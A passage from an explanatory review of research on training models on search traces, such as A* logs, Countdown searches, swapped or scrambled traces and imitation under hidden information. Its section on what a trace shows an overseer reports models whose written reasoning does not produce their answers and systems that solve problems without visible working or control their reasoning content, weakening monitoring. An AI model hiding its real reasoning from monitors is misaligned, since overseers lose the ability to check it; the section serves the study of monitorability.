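|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Solutions only | 90.3% | 86.8% |
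| 45 million | A* logs | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 45 million | A* logs, then three rounds of shortening | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 175 million | Solutions only | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 175 million | A* logs | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 757 million | Solutions only | 96.5% | 92.2% |

At 175 million parameters, training on logs did not increase the number of puzzles solved, but it raised the share solved with a shortest plan by 3.2 percentage points, or about six puzzles. Lehnert and colleagues had to leave out puzzles whose sequences exceeded 10,000 tokens, so the table doesn't cover the puzzles that needed the longest searches.

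The third row is the model they call *Searchformer*. They first trained a model on a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so that the model would write different logs for the same puzzle. They then sampled 32 outputs for each training puzzle, and the shortest output replaced the original in the training data if it ended in a shortest plan and had a shorter log. They trained the model further and repeated the procedure twice. On the puzzles it answered with a shortest plan, the final model's searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of the original A*.

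That figure needs some care because, as Opedal and colleagues explain, when A* has a suitable estimate, no other algorithm with the same estimate can examine fewer places and still guarantee a shortest path. Searchformer might have learned better estimates or better ways of breaking ties, or it might skip checks that the guarantee requires. It does miss the shortest plan on about 6% of puzzles. Its searches are shorter only in steps, since every token takes a pass through a network of 45 million parameters, while A* needs just a few arithmetic operations per step. Still, the model improved on its teacher's searches, which it could not have done by copying alone. The improvement came from selecting outputs by whether the plan was optimal and how long the search was.

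### Replacing the simulator with learned predictions

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, using 500,000 Countdown problems with four numbers each. Their traces came from twelve variants of breadth-first and depth-first search, guided by simple rules of thumb. These searches often stopped too early, and only about 285,000 reached the target. The solution-only model trained on a correct solution to every problem. Both models had 250 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps.

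The search-trained model was trained on fewer correct examples than the solution-only model, and on many examples of failure. On new sets of numbers, it still solved about twice as many problems, 51.27% compared with 25.73%.

The search-trained model also had a harder task than the programs it copied. When a search program tries 74 − 44, ordinary code computes 30 and updates the list of remaining numbers. The model has no such code, so it has to predict the result and the new list, then continue from its own prediction. It learned to do this fairly well, with errors in 0.8% of the states it explored and about two arithmetic mistakes per search. Learned prediction could replace the expert's code here because that code used no hidden facts.

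Training on search traces can fail without the failure showing in the training loss. *ChainSearch* (2026) describes a model trained on exploratory arithmetic traces that kept making arithmetic errors and losing track of its state, although its loss was stable. The remedy was to train the model first on random but valid steps that did not have to reach a target.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained their model further, either on its own successful searches or with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good outcomes instead of for matching examples. These methods added about five and six percentage points, respectively. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original search had failed. They also solved about 4% of a sample that none of the twelve search programs could solve.

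Moon and colleagues argue that this approach neglects the correct solutions. They found that a search-trained model solved 73% of problems when given the first correct step, and 92% when given the first two. But a search that starts with a perfect step is unlike what the model normally writes, and training on such examples might damage its ability to search. So they took the model's failed searches, replaced one explored branch in each with the correct next step, cut everything after it, and let the model continue. After training on these repaired searches and then reinforcement learning, the model solved 75% of problems with familiar targets and 73% with new ones, compared with 65% and 66% after reinforcement learning without the repaired searches. The solutions evidently contained useful information that the traces lacked.

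### One long search or many short attempts?

The Countdown result of 51% against 26% is an uneven comparison, because the search-trained model can use up to 4,096 tokens to try one candidate after another, while the solution-only model gets a single try. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gives the solution-only model the same amount of computation by letting it make many separate attempts.

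They estimate the cost of writing T tokens as

cost(T) = L · [F · T + d · T(T + 1)/2]

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network, and F is the work that one layer does on a token by itself. The last term covers looking back at earlier tokens, and it makes long texts disproportionately expensive. Their Countdown model has 8 layers and a width of 512, which gives an F of about 2.2 million. One search of 4,096 tokens then costs as much as 46 attempts of 128 tokens, although it contains only as many tokens as 32 of them.

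The solution-only model beat the search-trained model on Countdown at every equal compute budget, even though it was trained on only the 285,000 problems that the depth-first search had solved. The search-trained model was also trained on the 215,000 that the search failed to solve. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the search-trained model did better.

The depth of the problem explains much of this difference. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three calculations, but a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. If a puzzle needs three correct choices and a model gets each one right half the time, a single attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time, and at least one of 46 attempts succeeds 99.8% of the time. If a puzzle needs 50 correct choices and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, a single attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time, and at least one of 46 attempts succeeds 21% of the time. Each separate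 attempt starts from scratch, whereas a search can keep its good choices and change the last bad one.

Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the depth. When they chained two Countdown problems together, the solution-only model's lead shrank or disappeared. The search-trained model's lead on Sudoku shrank in the larger of two networks when they filled in ten more cells of each puzzle, but the smaller one showed no clear trend.

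The quality of the search being copied also matters, because a model that faithfully copies a weak planner will inherit its limits. On Countdown, the depth-first program solved only 57% of the problems, and the search-trained model made many of the same mistakes. The solution-only model usually found an answer within ten attempts. It also improved with size, while enlarging the search-trained model from 3 million to 144 million parameters brought no improvement. On Sudoku, where the program solved nearly every puzzle, both kinds of model improved with size.

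Writing out every step can also be wasteful. Qin and colleagues trained another model on logs that left out one intermediate step, which the model had to work out internally. It solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the model that wrote out every step, and came close to the solution-only model at equal computation. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but not enough to outperform the solution-only model.

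This comparison does favour separate attempts in one respect, because a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, so somebody has to check them all. Checking is trivial in Countdown and Sudoku, but the checker is in effect an extra tool at test time. Without a checker, choosing the most common answer did about as well as a single attempt. The Countdown result may not hold for problems whose answers are hard to check.

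After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on the same training problems, the search-trained model solved nearly 70% of problems at the largest budget, compared with 57% for the program it had copied. Its searches also became less like the program's. The solution-only model became much better at its first attempt, solving over 40% of problems, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them hardly helped. Search traces may therefore be more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning than as something to imitate exactly.

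### Are efficient searches better examples?

In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) found that less efficient search traces made better training data than the most efficient ones in a task where every trace leads to the right answer. Their small transformers had to find the path with the lowest total weight through a graph with weighted connections and up to seven layers.

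The efficient method finds the path with the lowest total edge weight to every point in one layer before it moves to the next, and takes about 33 steps on average. A depth-first search follows one path at a time and has to revise its totals whenever it finds a better path to a point it has already visited, so it takes about 58 steps. With the same budget of 128 million training tokens, the model trained on depth-first traces was more accurate on new graphs, even though its longer traces meant it trained on about a third fewer graphs. When both models trained on the same number of graphs, the difference in accuracy was larger. A model trained on answers alone did not generalise to the larger graphs at all, even with about 340,000 examples.

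Repeating every step of the efficient method twice made traces even longer than the depth-first ones, but accuracy fell slightly, so extra length was not the reason. Exploring in random order took 43 steps and gave the worst results of the three exploration orders. Alberghi and colleagues think predictability explains the pattern. A depth-first step usually extends the path just mentioned in the trace, so the model can predict the next token with more confidence. Confidence correlates with accuracy, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove that higher confidence causes higher accuracy.

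Randomness in the traces can also send a model into loops. In one data set, the efficient method ignored half of its completed steps at random and had to redo them later. When a model trained on these traces always wrote its most likely next token, its searches averaged 231 steps and it found the best path 18% of the time. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities instead cut the average to 74 steps and raised the accuracy to 81%.

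These findings are compatible with those of Qin and colleagues, since an inefficient search can be easier to learn and still take more tokens to run. Qin and colleagues counted every token the model wrote against it, while Alberghi and colleagues did not penalise the longer traces of depth-first search at test time. The depth-first program in Qin and colleagues' study also often failed to solve the problem, which limited how well a model could do by copying it, whereas depth-first search always succeeds in the layered graphs.

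The experiments hold different things equal, which accounts for part of their disagreement:

| Comparison | Training problems | Amount of training | Computation per test problem | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehnert and colleagues, mazes | Equal | Equal steps, but longer sequences for logs | More for logs | A* logs |
| Gandhi and colleagues, Countdown | Equal, but only 57% of searches succeed | Equal steps | More for searches | Searches |
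| Qin and colleagues, Countdown | 500,000 searches or 285,000 solutions | Until the loss levelled off | Equal | Solutions |
| Qin and colleagues, Sudoku | Nearly equal | Until the loss levelled off | Equal | Searches |
| Alberghi and colleagues, depth-first or layer by layer | Fewer for depth-first | Equal tokens | More for depth-first | Depth-first |

None of these comparisons holds everything equal. The maze results are most relevant to someone with few training problems, and the results of Qin and colleagues to someone who will run the model many times.

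### Search traces for existing language models

The models discussed so far were all trained from scratch on an artificial language. Opedal and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to prove statements written in English. A proof counted as correct only if every step it needed was correct. Before fine-tuning, the models' accuracy was close to zero.

The traces came from three kinds of search: one with no estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, one with a rough estimate, and one with the true distance. On a data set of fairly small problems, traces made with either estimate gave higher accuracy than traces made without one. On larger problems, models trained on traces made with the true distance had low accuracy, though the proofs they got right were short. Traces made without an estimate gave the highest accuracy and the longest proofs.

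The true distance is a kind of privileged tool, because a program has to solve the problem to compute it. Traces made with it contain few wrong turns and no record of how the search avoided them, so training on them is similar to training on solutions. Opedal and colleagues conclude that the true distance is hard to learn when there are many possible steps, and they expect that training on more than the 2,000 problems they used would help.

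Adding reinforcement learning brought the 3-billion-parameter model to 93.5% on the smaller problems. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given only a few examples in its prompt, reached 79.6%. Rewarding correctness alone generally gave the highest accuracy, while rewards that also used A*'s costs gave shorter searches.

Fine-tuning can also copy the length of a search without its benefits. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that a model averaged 8,361 tokens per problem after training on written demonstrations, up from 7,148 before, mostly because its failed attempts became longer. Yet it backtracked to correct itself less often. Reinforcement learning left the average length almost unchanged and shifted backtracking towards problems the model could solve.

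In real tasks, a searcher often learns how promising a step is only after taking it. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with trees whose branches and rewards are hidden at first. At each step, the model picks a node to visit, and the environment reveals that node's branches and a noisy estimate of its value. Small transformers trained on traces of several search algorithms found the best reward about as often as the algorithms did.

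For algorithms that walk down the tree from the top at every step, however, the models chose their next nodes with noticeably different probabilities than the algorithms did. Kim and colleagues suggest this is partly because the traces recorded the node each walk reached but not the walk itself, so the model had to do that part of the computation in one pass. Matching a planner's results therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the planner's method.

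Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on searches through linked academic papers. The share of runs that found the target paper rose from 26% to 50%. Letting an external search program choose which paper to visit next raised the original model's score only to 29%, and the fine-tuned model's to 55%. The fine-tuned model's 5-point gain is smaller than the reported margin of about 8 points, but Kim and colleagues still think an external search program may be more practical where one is available.

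## Does a model trained on search traces learn the search?

A model that had learned A* from its logs would find a route through any maze that has one, as A* does, and each log it wrote would be a valid run of the algorithm on the maze it was given. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested for both properties in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, with A* logs in the same "create" and "close" format as Searchformer's.

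Their checker replays a generated log line by line and keeps its own lists of open and closed cells. A log that passes has *trace validity*. In the eleven-cell maze, it would reject a log that creates B2, which is a wall, or one that closes A3 before creating it. It would also reject a legal search followed by a plan that doesn't match it. But it doesn't require the model to close the cell with the smallest f each time, so a valid trace may not be the search A* would have run. A plan counts as correct if it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, even if a shorter one exists.

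Five programs generated the test mazes. Wilson's method, Kruskal's method and a randomised depth-first method produce corridors without loops, so only one route connects any two cells. "Drunkard's walk" generates caves with open chambers and loops. The fifth program, from the Searchformer experiments, places walls at random over 30% to 50% of the grid. Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on Wilson mazes and others on random-wall mazes.

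The model trained on Wilson mazes with correct traces solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct plans came after a valid trace, meaning one that obeyed the rules of the search. For the model trained on random-wall mazes, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%, so almost a fifth of its correct plans came after an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues also found correct plans after invalid traces in the models that Lehnert and colleagues had trained.

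The Wilson model had not learned a procedure that works in every maze. It solved no caves or random-wall mazes. It solved five of 100 trivial problems with the start and goal in open space, and it often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

Longer searches also defeated it. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* logs had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, then tested it on shorter and longer ones:

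| Length of the A* log | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Longer logs have more places to go wrong, so some decline is natural. If every token had the same chance of ruining the plan, a success rate of 67.8% at a typical length of 2,250 tokens would imply about 92% at 500 tokens and 48% at 4,250. The model did much worse than this on both shorter and longer logs, so it seems to have learned something tied to the lengths it trained on.

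### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training examples. Each maze kept its own correct plan but came with the log of a search through some other maze, with a different start and goal. The table shows the share of correct plans for models trained on these swapped traces, on correct traces, and on solutions alone.

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
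|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

On Wilson mazes, the model trained on irrelevant, swapped traces did about as well as the one trained on correct traces and eight times as well as the one trained on none. On caves, which neither random-wall model had seen in training, the model trained on swapped traces scored 95.4% and the one trained on correct traces scored 62.1%. A second pair of training runs from different starting weights gave 87.8% and 66.3%, so the advantage of swapped traces is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The models trained on swapped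 traces never wrote a valid trace.

Swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy. With 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. When all of them were swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude from this U-shaped pattern that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. A mixture is especially hard to learn, because the model cannot tell from the maze whether the trace should describe that maze or another one.

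Reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the plan raised accuracy but did not improve trace validity. The Wilson model with correct traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its trace validity stayed at 97% to 98%. The random-wall model improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on random-wall mazes, but the share of its correct plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Newly solved mazes with invalid traces can't explain all of the fall, because the share of *all* mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace also dropped, from about 46% to 39%. The swapped models again did best, reaching 99.5% on Wilson mazes and 98.5% on random-wall mazes.

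### Why would an irrelevant trace help?

Under the theory of CoT information, a swapped trace has no value. It is unrelated to the maze it is paired with, so every candidate rule for finding routes predicts it equally well, and it can't help rule out the wrong ones. An ideal learner would need as many examples with swapped traces as with no traces at all.

But a real network may fail to find a rule even when its data determine that rule, as in the path-star puzzle. The solution-only model was trained on 500,000 mazes, so it may have had enough examples. If it did, the swapped traces made a good rule easier to find or compute without adding information about it, which doesn't contradict the theory.

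Extra computation is one way this could happen. A long trace gives the network thousands more positions at which to process the maze before it outputs a plan. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in 2024 that meaningless filler tokens could replace written steps with little loss on a problem whose parts can be solved in parallel. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review that the filler did not replace steps that build on one another.

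The same limit should apply to swapped traces, because their tokens come from another maze during training and the network can't learn to store results in them. The extra positions let the network do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Route-finding suits parallel computation, as the doubling method for the eleven-cell maze showed.

Swapped logs also contain some general information about grids, such as which coordinates are neighbours and how costs add up along a path. Learning to predict them may give the network useful features, and the maze experiments don't separate this benefit from that of the extra computation.

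Neither explanation accounts for swapped traces doing better than correct ones, but the difficulty of A* itself might. A model trained on correct traces has to keep track of hundreds of open cells and their scores, and if its plan relies on the log, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Training on swapped traces doesn't reward relying on the log. Across the five kinds of test maze, the random-wall model trained on correct traces wrote logs too malformed for the checker to read in 31% of cases, compared with 4% for the swapped model. Much of the gap may therefore come from failures to write a long, demanding text.

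The solution-only baseline also needs a closer look, because 10% is very low for a model that has seen half a million solved mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report no solution-only model for random-wall mazes, where the swapped traces did so well. They did fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the logs written in English:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Wilson | Depth-first | Caves |
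|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Solutions only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, since training on swapped traces still greatly improved on the untrained model. But training on solutions alone improved it slightly more. Compared with solutions alone, swapped traces gave no gain on corridor mazes and lowered the score on caves by 23 percentage points. Correct traces raised the score by 21 points on the depth-first mazes, which have long corridors, and every correct plan there came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may already have been trained on maze problems. Even so, irrelevant traces gave a large benefit only where the solution-only model was very weak.

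### Problems that need more steps in sequence

Puduppully and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the maze study, repeated the swap with arithmetic word problems. Each problem defines a set of quantities in terms of one another and asks for one of them. The correct trace shows the calculation of each necessary quantity in order. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 22. A model that always answers 0 is right about 15% of the time. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on problems of up to 15 operations.

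| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Correct, first 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Correct, first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

Swapped traces were slightly worse than no trace. The 81.7% is that high only because most of the test problems were short. The model trained on swapped traces correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations, which a network can evidently solve without producing intermediate steps, but at 20 operations it was barely better than always answering 0. The model trained on correct traces still solved 83.3% of the 20-operation problems.

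Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, whereas longer arithmetic problems require more sequential steps. This fits the limit on what filler can do. It also fits the theory that, once a computation is too long for the network to do without writing out steps, only informative traces reduce the number of training examples needed.

The results in the scrambled rows don't fit easily with a simple rule that traces must be correct. These models were trained on traces in which the tokens of the opening sentences had been shuffled together into a single block. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences affected about 21% of the tokens, and the models learned to write the scrambled block too. No trace they wrote passed the checker, yet this amount of scrambling did not reduce accuracy. Two runs with correct traces differed by ten points at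 23 operations, so the small differences in that column are not meaningful. Even with 30% scrambled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model trained without traces. The intact later sentences, and perhaps the names and numbers in the scrambled block, still contained results that the model could use.

### Learning an algorithm from its answers

A version of this dispute arose earlier in research on *neural algorithmic reasoning*, which trains networks to carry out textbook algorithms such as sorting and shortest-path search. This research mostly uses *graph neural networks*, which hold a list of numbers for each node of a graph and repeatedly update it from the neighbouring nodes. The standard benchmark, CLRS, supplies the algorithm's intermediate states as "hints". A network can train on the hints or on the final answers alone, and it can repeat its update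 many times either way. Comparing the two kinds of training is therefore close to the control missing from the procedure-cloning experiments.

There is a good case for hints. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that without them, nothing distinguishes one correct sorting algorithm from another, because they all turn the same input into the same output. Early networks trained only on inputs and outputs also did poorly. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) adds that hints should push a network towards the rule for a single step and away from a shortcut to the answer. Hints also let researchers check whether the network follows the intended algorithm.

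Training networks on an algorithm's intermediate steps, called hints, has not always helped. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) compared training with and without hints and found that hints mostly lowered accuracy on problems unlike the training data. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) dropped the hints, changed the architecture and added a training objective that regularises the network's intermediate computations. Their networks were competitive with hint-trained ones across the benchmark and much better at sorting.

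One likely reason is that a hint commits the network to one way of computing the answer. Insertion sort moves one item at a time, which suits an ordinary processor but makes poor use of a network that updates every node at once. A network trained without hints may learn steps that suit it better. Likewise, A* may have been an awkward algorithm for the maze models to imitate.

This evidence transfers only partly to language models. A graph neural network carries its intermediate results internally from one update to the next, so it computes in many steps whether or not anyone labels them, while a transformer has to write its results down. A network trained without hints to sort lists may also sort perfectly without running insertion sort, and it leaves no record of its steps to compare with the algorithm's.

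### What a trace shows an overseer

An overseer who reads a trace before an AI system acts wants to know how the system chose its action. But a cloned trace can look just like the expert's reasoning even if it did not produce the action. In 7% to 8% of their outputs, the maze models trained on correct traces wrote a legal search and then gave a plan that did not follow from it, so an overseer who read only the search would have expected a different route.

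The word problems contain subtler cases. Suppose each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the gut). To count these organs in one manatee, the model should add 21 and 18. If it adds the number of manatees, also 21, to the number of ilea, it gets the right sum by the wrong reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues' checker catches this because it compares the quantities used in each step with the ones that step should use.

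The model trained only on valid traces rarely made such mistakes on problems of familiar length. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers had invalid traces. At 23 operations, 31.6% did, and just over half of those traces passed every check of format and arithmetic. Many of the wrong steps didn't affect the answer because two quantities happened to be equal or a later multiplication by zero erased the error. Both are common with numbers below 23, so the exact share may not carry over to other tasks. The increase on unfamiliar inputs is more worrying, because that is where an overseer most needs the trace.

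A model can also copy the appearance of good planning. The traces in the original training data calculate only what the question requires. Models trained on them do the same, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the models plan. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculate everything, its own traces included about 2.5 unnecessary quantities on 15-operation problems. They also tested the model trained on the original kind of trace by keeping the problem text the same but asking about a different quantity. It usually adapted, but when it did unnecessary work, 89% to 97% of that work led towards the answer to the original question.

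A trace's validity and its influence on the action need separate tests, because a valid trace may have no effect on the answer, and the scrambled traces were invalid but useful. To measure influence, an experimenter can change the trace and see whether the answer changes, as Hu and Clune did when they gave their Thought Cloning agent the solver's thoughts in place of its own. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested language models trained with reinforcement learning by replacing each model's trace with one of similar length from another problem and measuring the probability of the original answer. The average probability fell for every model, so the answers depended on the content of the traces. Swapping traces at test time differs from training on swapped traces, and this result suggests that the maze models are a poor guide to how such language models use their reasoning.

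Researchers disagree about how much weight to give written reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues think it is unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings, and would have an independent verifier check the solutions instead. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues object even to calling these tokens "reasoning". They speculate that the tokens are a scaffold that helps the model fit itself to a solution. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares this to mumbling words to jog one's memory. Every researcher interviewed for the article accepted that negative findings, especially those from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest systems.

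Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, agree that reading the reasoning is imperfect and will miss some misbehaviour. They still consider it promising enough to invest in alongside other methods, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. These positions are fairly close, because a monitor can be useful even if some traces aren't valid derivations, provided that signs of misbehaviour show up often enough. The arithmetic results suggest expecting such signs when a model can't solve a task without writing, since it then has to put something useful in its trace. Puduppully and colleagues caution that even a necessary trace can contain the wrong derivation.

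Fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

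Overseers could instead examine the network's activations. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of ChainSearch, their 3-million-parameter model that solves arithmetic puzzles by written search. By the end of a search, a classifier could rank a successful run above a failed one about 94% of the time. But when they pushed the activations in the direction associated with success, the model's reasoning did not reliably improve. An internal signal can therefore predict whether a search will succeed without the search relying on it, so internal signals need the same tests of influence as written traces.

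## What is lost when the expert used information the learner cannot see?

In the mazes and word problems of the last section, the learner saw everything that determined the expert's answer, so more data or more computation could in principle close the gap between them. Many experts, however, know something about the situation that the learner can't observe, and neither data nor computation can make up for that. For example, a shortest-path program that labels data for a household robot may have the floor plan of the whole building, while the robot sees only the room it is in.

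### Two kinds of privileged tool

A *privileged tool* is any resource that the expert used and the learner lacks at test time, such as a simulator, a map or a sensor. Some only save computation, such as a chess engine's search code when the learner can see the whole board. Others supply information, such as the layout of unseen rooms, the position of an object behind a box, or a list of patients arriving tomorrow.

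The same tool can make an expert impossible to copy exactly for one learner but not for another, depending on whether the learner's observations, including anything it remembers, determine the expert's action. If they do, a perfect copy exists, though the learner still has to find it and have enough computation to run it. If they don't, no policy available to the learner will match the expert in every situation.

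| Expert | What the learner sees | Does that determine the expert's action? |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | The whole maze | Yes |
| Breadth-first search | The four cells around the robot | No |
| Tree search that draws new random events in each simulation | The game screen | Yes, apart from chance in the search itself |
| Tree search in an exact copy of the game, including its random seed | The game screen | No, if later random events affect the choice |
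| Robot script that reads object coordinates | A camera image | Mostly, if the image shows the objects clearly |

Breadth-first search needs a map with the coordinates of every obstacle, which Yang and colleagues describe as expensive to obtain. Their learner instead received a picture of the maze that showed every wall, so the map held no extra information and only saved the work of reading the picture. If the search breaks ties between equally short routes at random, nobody can predict which route it will pick, but this does no harm because either route is good. The learner only needs to be able to work out how likely the expert is to choose each one.

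Tree search can also use information that the learner lacks, though less obviously. Computer games usually generate their random events from a *seed*, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence. A planner that simulates the future in an exact copy of the game, including the seed, has access to the events that will actually happen. Suppose an enemy is about to appear on the left or the right, and the screen looks the same either way. This planner always steps to the safe side in advance, but the learner can't predict which side that is from the screen. If the planner's simulations draw new random events instead, it has to find a position that is reasonable in both cases, and the learner can copy that choice. In Yang and colleagues' miniature Atari games, any demonstrated move that relied on a particular seed's future events would have been unpredictable from the screen.

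The script for the sweeping robot read the positions of objects and the points where they touched. A network can estimate the centre of a pile from a clear image, so for that purpose the coordinates mostly saved the script from having to process an image. If a spatula hid a contact point, however, the script would have information that the image lacked. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), which studies robots that partly block their own view while retrieving objects, points out that different states of the teacher can give the student the same observation yet require different actions.

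Memory can change the result of the test. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves the same bound on the imitation gap when the learner can fully recover the expert's hidden information from its history as when the expert has none. Failing the test doesn't always rule out matching the expert's performance, since there may be another way to achieve it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns while the learner gets only video recordings. It offers an efficient algorithm for deciding whether proper imitation is possible when the expert and the learner observe different things over a series of actions.

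### The best imitator plays an average

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what a perfect imitator does when it can't see what the expert sees. Write s for the full state, including everything that has happened so far, and o = f(s) for the part the learner observes. The learner has only a *partial observation* if f gives the same output for states that differ. Its policy π(a | o) must then treat those states alike, while the expert's policy π_E(a | s) need not. The behavioural cloning loss becomes

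J(π) = E[ −Σ_a π_E(a | s) · log π(a | f(s)) ]

Now group the states by what the learner observes. Within a group, log π(a | o) is the same for every state, so we can replace the expert's probabilities with their average over the group:

π̄(a | o) = E[ π_E(a | s), given f(s) = o ]

The loss for the group is then −Σ_a π̄(a | o) · log π(a | o). To compare π̄ with any other policy π, subtract the loss of π from the loss of π̄ and use the fact that log x is at most x − 1:

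Σ_a π̄ · log(π / π̄) ≤ Σ_a π̄ · (π / π̄ − 1) = Σ_a (π − π̄) ≤ 0

The sums run over the actions that π̄ sometimes takes. No imitator has a lower loss than π̄, so the best imitator averages the expert's actions over all the states that look the same to the learner, weighted by how often each state occurs in training.

Even unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy can't make up for information that the expert used and the learner cannot see. If the expert goes left in half of the states that look alike to the learner and right in the other half, the cloning loss in those states can't fall below 1 bit. If the expert were a deterministic planner that saw only what the learner sees, the learner could match it with a loss of zero.

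For a continuous action such as a steering angle, and a squared-error loss, the same argument implies that the learner will choose the average angle. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, and the learner can't see the obstacle, the learner will drive straight at it. Osa and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a person guides a robot around an obstacle it can't sense, and the robot then makes the same detour when nothing is in the way.

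Osa and colleagues also mention the reverse mismatch, where the learner has information the expert lacks. A person who guides a robot's arm towards an object by hand may not see what the robot's camera sees. The robot may be able to copy the movement exactly, but a different grasp might have suited it better.

### Four doors

Averaging is harmless when every action in the average is good in every state of the group. Weihs and colleagues designed a task called *Poisoned Doors* to show what happens when some actions are good in only some of those states. In the version with four doors, door 1 has a combination lock and always gives a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. In each episode, one of them, chosen at random, gives 2 and the other two give −2. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it.

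The learner sees the same four doors every time. Averaged over episodes, the expert opens doors 2, 3 and 4 a third of the time each and never touches door 1, so that is what the best imitator does too. Its expected reward is

(1/3) · 2 + (2/3) · (−2) = −2/3

| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Expert, which knows the doors | 2 |
| Enter the correct code at door 1 | 1 |
| Pick any of the four doors at random, guessing the code | about −1/2 |
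| Best imitator of the expert | −2/3 |

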